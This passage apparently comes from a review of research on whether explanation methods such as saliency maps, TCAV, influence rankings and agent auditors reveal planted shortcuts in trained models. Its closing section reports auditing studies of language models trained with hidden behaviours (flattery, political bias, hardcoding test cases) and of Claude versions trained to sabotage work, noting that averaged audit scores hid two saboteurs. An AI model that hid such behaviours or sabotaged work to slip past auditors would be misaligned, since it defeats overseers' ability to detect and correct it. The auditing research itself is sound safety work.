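| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
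| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the model relied on it. But the maps for the normal model, which ignored the tag, were nearly as close to the ideal. For dog breeds, the gradient map was even closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the tag.

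Some of the apparent false alarms may come from similarity between blank areas of the maps. The ideal map is blank apart from the tag, so any faint map resembles it to some extent, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the maps for hand X-rays as quite faint.

The result for clean images is also less clear than the paper suggests. It concludes that the maps would not alert a user, but by its own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. The paper lacks the same comparison for two normal models, which would show how much maps vary anyway. A user usually has only one model and could not make the comparison.

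No method reliably highlighted the blur. Similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. However, the appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays under what seems to be another name for the same measure, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

### Concepts and influence rankings

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept defined by example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when given examples of them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. A user who did not suspect the tag would test only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, and their scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models.

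Influence functions gave a similar result. For a test image with the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images also had the artifact if the model was faulty, even when the artifact was the blur. But the user has to choose such a test image and notice what the training images have in common.

One common check on influence rankings was misleading. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class, on the assumption that a good model treats members of a class as similar. Faulty models scored higher on this check, presumably because the artifact made images of the affected class more alike. The rankings came from simple linear models trained to imitate the networks, so they may not exactly match the networks' own influence scores.

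### A study with 200 participants

To see how people interpret such explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible artifacts. The table shows the median ratings.

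| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model. Among the informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

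The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants, who rated the faulty model 3 with any of the three methods and 4 without one. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated it below the normal model, so these explanations may have raised some doubt about it. Influence rankings lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests they made participants more skeptical in general without helping them tell the models apart.

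A rating does not show whether anyone identified the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did ask their nine graduate students to name it, but the students knew there was one to find.

### Whether the explanations contain the information

People may fail to find an artifact because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because people cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a classifier.

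The explainer divergence score measures how well a classifier can tell faulty models from normal ones when given only the explanation of a single prediction. For each of three artifacts (a square, a stripe and noise), 100 faulty and 100 normal models were trained on two datasets of simple shapes. The classifier learned from explanations produced by 70 models of each type, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each type. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

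The name comes from information theory. If $P_f$ and $P_n$ are the distributions of explanations from faulty and normal models, the average loss of a perfect detector, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_f,P_n)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if both types of model produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never coincide. Real detectors were often too far from perfect for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Each range below covers the three artifacts.

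| Method | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (shapes in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| TracIn | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the detector identified faulty models from IG maps at least 98 percent of the time, even when the image had no artifact and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign in those maps that the model was faulty.

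They also found a weakness in the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. They constructed perfect maps and maps of pure noise, which scored 1.00 and 0.97 on detection of a known artifact. The detector's accuracy was 0.82 for the perfect maps and 0.51 for the noise. This supports the suspicion that a high similarity to the ideal map can mean very little.

The two studies are compatible. The detector learned from 70 models that relied on the artifact it was looking for, so someone had to know the artifact to plant it. A person with one suspect model has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations contain information about the artifact, but not that anyone could extract it without knowing what the artifact is. A closer test of whether the detector can find an unknown artifact would train it on some artifacts and test it on others.

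### Altering the labels as well as the inputs

A model trained on data with a planted artifact may also use legitimate features, which makes it hard to say what a correct attribution would be. To solve this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, changed the labels before planting the artifact. With two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then planted an artifact that matched the new label. A model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. This limit is 50 percent when $r=0.5$, so a model with 95 percent accuracy must rely almost entirely on the artifact.

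Researchers trained 100 models to distinguish similar bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue as the artifact. In the 70 models that exceeded 95 percent accuracy, almost all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered part of the image. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, assigned 69 percent to that part, which covered 40 percent of the image on average. Methods often failed to show that a model had based its prediction on the absence of a watermark. Making an artifact more or less visible had no consistent effect on the scores, except that SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks, which a person would be most likely to notice anyway.

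Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention mechanism classified over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words, received only 8.6 percent of the attention.

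In a variant, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, while those in the first half were set at random to all "a" or all "the". Over 11 training runs, the useless articles received about 13 percent of the attention and the useful ones 12 percent, although each group made up only about 4 percent of the words, so high attention on the useless articles was a false alarm. Adding up the scores over the dataset would still put "a" and "the" on a word list, but the list would not show that only half of them mattered.

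Attention may be an especially poor guide. Models that select words and then classify the review from those words alone nearly always selected the right articles in the simpler test, but in the variant they too selected some useless articles and missed useful ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method on a planted artifact before relying on it. Given the false alarms on normal models, a second test on a model known to ignore the artifact also seems worthwhile.

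### Why false alarms are hard to rule out

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models that differed in how much a feature affected their predictions, and found that some attribution methods were more prone to false alarms than others.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves limits on attribution methods that, like IG, are complete and linear. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Such methods can give a feature a positive score even though increasing the feature would not raise the output, or a score of zero even though the output is sensitive to it. Models with identical scores can also respond very differently to the same edit. The theorems don't show how common such cases are in trained classifiers, but they are a good reason to verify a candidate feature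 by changing it.

### From images to text

Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and left open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. The closest equivalent in text depends on the type of artifact. A hospital tag is like a planted token, because both occupy a specific place that a method can highlight. A blurred background is more like word overlap, text length or a news agency's style, because it is spread over the whole input. Attribution scores will therefore probably have the same trouble with these text features as they had with blur. Influence rankings, however, responded to blur when the test image contained it. Similarly, Han and colleagues found many training pairs with high word overlap when they started from a test pair that had it.

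Text has one clear advantage over images because the same word can recur in thousands of inputs. Researchers can add up its scores and read a ranked list, whereas the participants in the image study had to judge from explanations of individual predictions. A rating like "8/10" on a ranked list is also easy to name. But words are harder to judge than hospital tags, because a tag should not affect a diagnosis, while "not" is both an artifact and a legitimate feature in NLI.

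False alarms are the least studied part of the problem in text. Bastings and colleagues measured how highly planted tokens ranked in models that relied on them, but not in models that ignored them.

### Language models as searchers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used AI models to search for artifacts. This makes blind tests easier to repeat, because each new run of an AI agent starts without the knowledge of the answer that would prevent a person from retaking the test.

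Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tested a search on sound recordings. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. Their method finds the parts of each clip that matter most to the prediction and has six audio-language models describe them. Another language model condenses the descriptions into a few concepts, and the method keeps only those supported by descriptions from at least three of the six models.

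Four of the five classifiers recognized the target sound significantly less often without its companion sound, so they had learned a shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter, male speech and, for clips of liquids with a woman talking, "speaking". For birds with wind, it gave only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier was trained on clips of dogs with clocks but did not rely on the clocks, and the method correctly did not report them.

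That fifth classifier is the best evidence about false alarms. The method also never flagged a companion sound for classifiers trained without one, but this is weaker evidence because their clips apparently did not contain that sound. The method did produce some false leads, including "explosion" for applause.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also designs its own experiments. It generates and edits images, forms a hypothesis about what an image model relies on, and predicts which new images will score high or low. If the predictions fail, it revises the hypothesis and starts again. The agent searched 130 simulated models, each of which gave an object a lower score when some attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, was missing. Its descriptions predicted the models'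 behavior better than those of agents that did not check their own conclusions.

Pairs of attributes were harder. The agent found both attributes in four of five cases when the model needed both, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds only to men. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's expectations. All 130 models had a dependency, so the benchmark does not show what the agent would report about a model without one.

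The largest blind test on language models concerns planted behaviors instead of dataset artifacts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent.

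Tools that inspect a model's internal activations helped less, and the agent often failed to use what they found. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. Their score does not penalize the nine other guesses, and every model had a hidden behavior, so the results also provide little information about false alarms.

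Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

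The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The task was easier than an open search, though, because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it.

The experimenters knew the answer in all of these tests, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a search in which nobody did. The researchers ranked harmful training texts by influence and found that training on the more influential ones made language models misbehave more often. They then looked for what those texts had in common, but found no convincing explanation. Influence was somewhat correlated with how wrong and how assertive a text was, but selecting texts by these two qualities worked less well than selecting them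 by influence.
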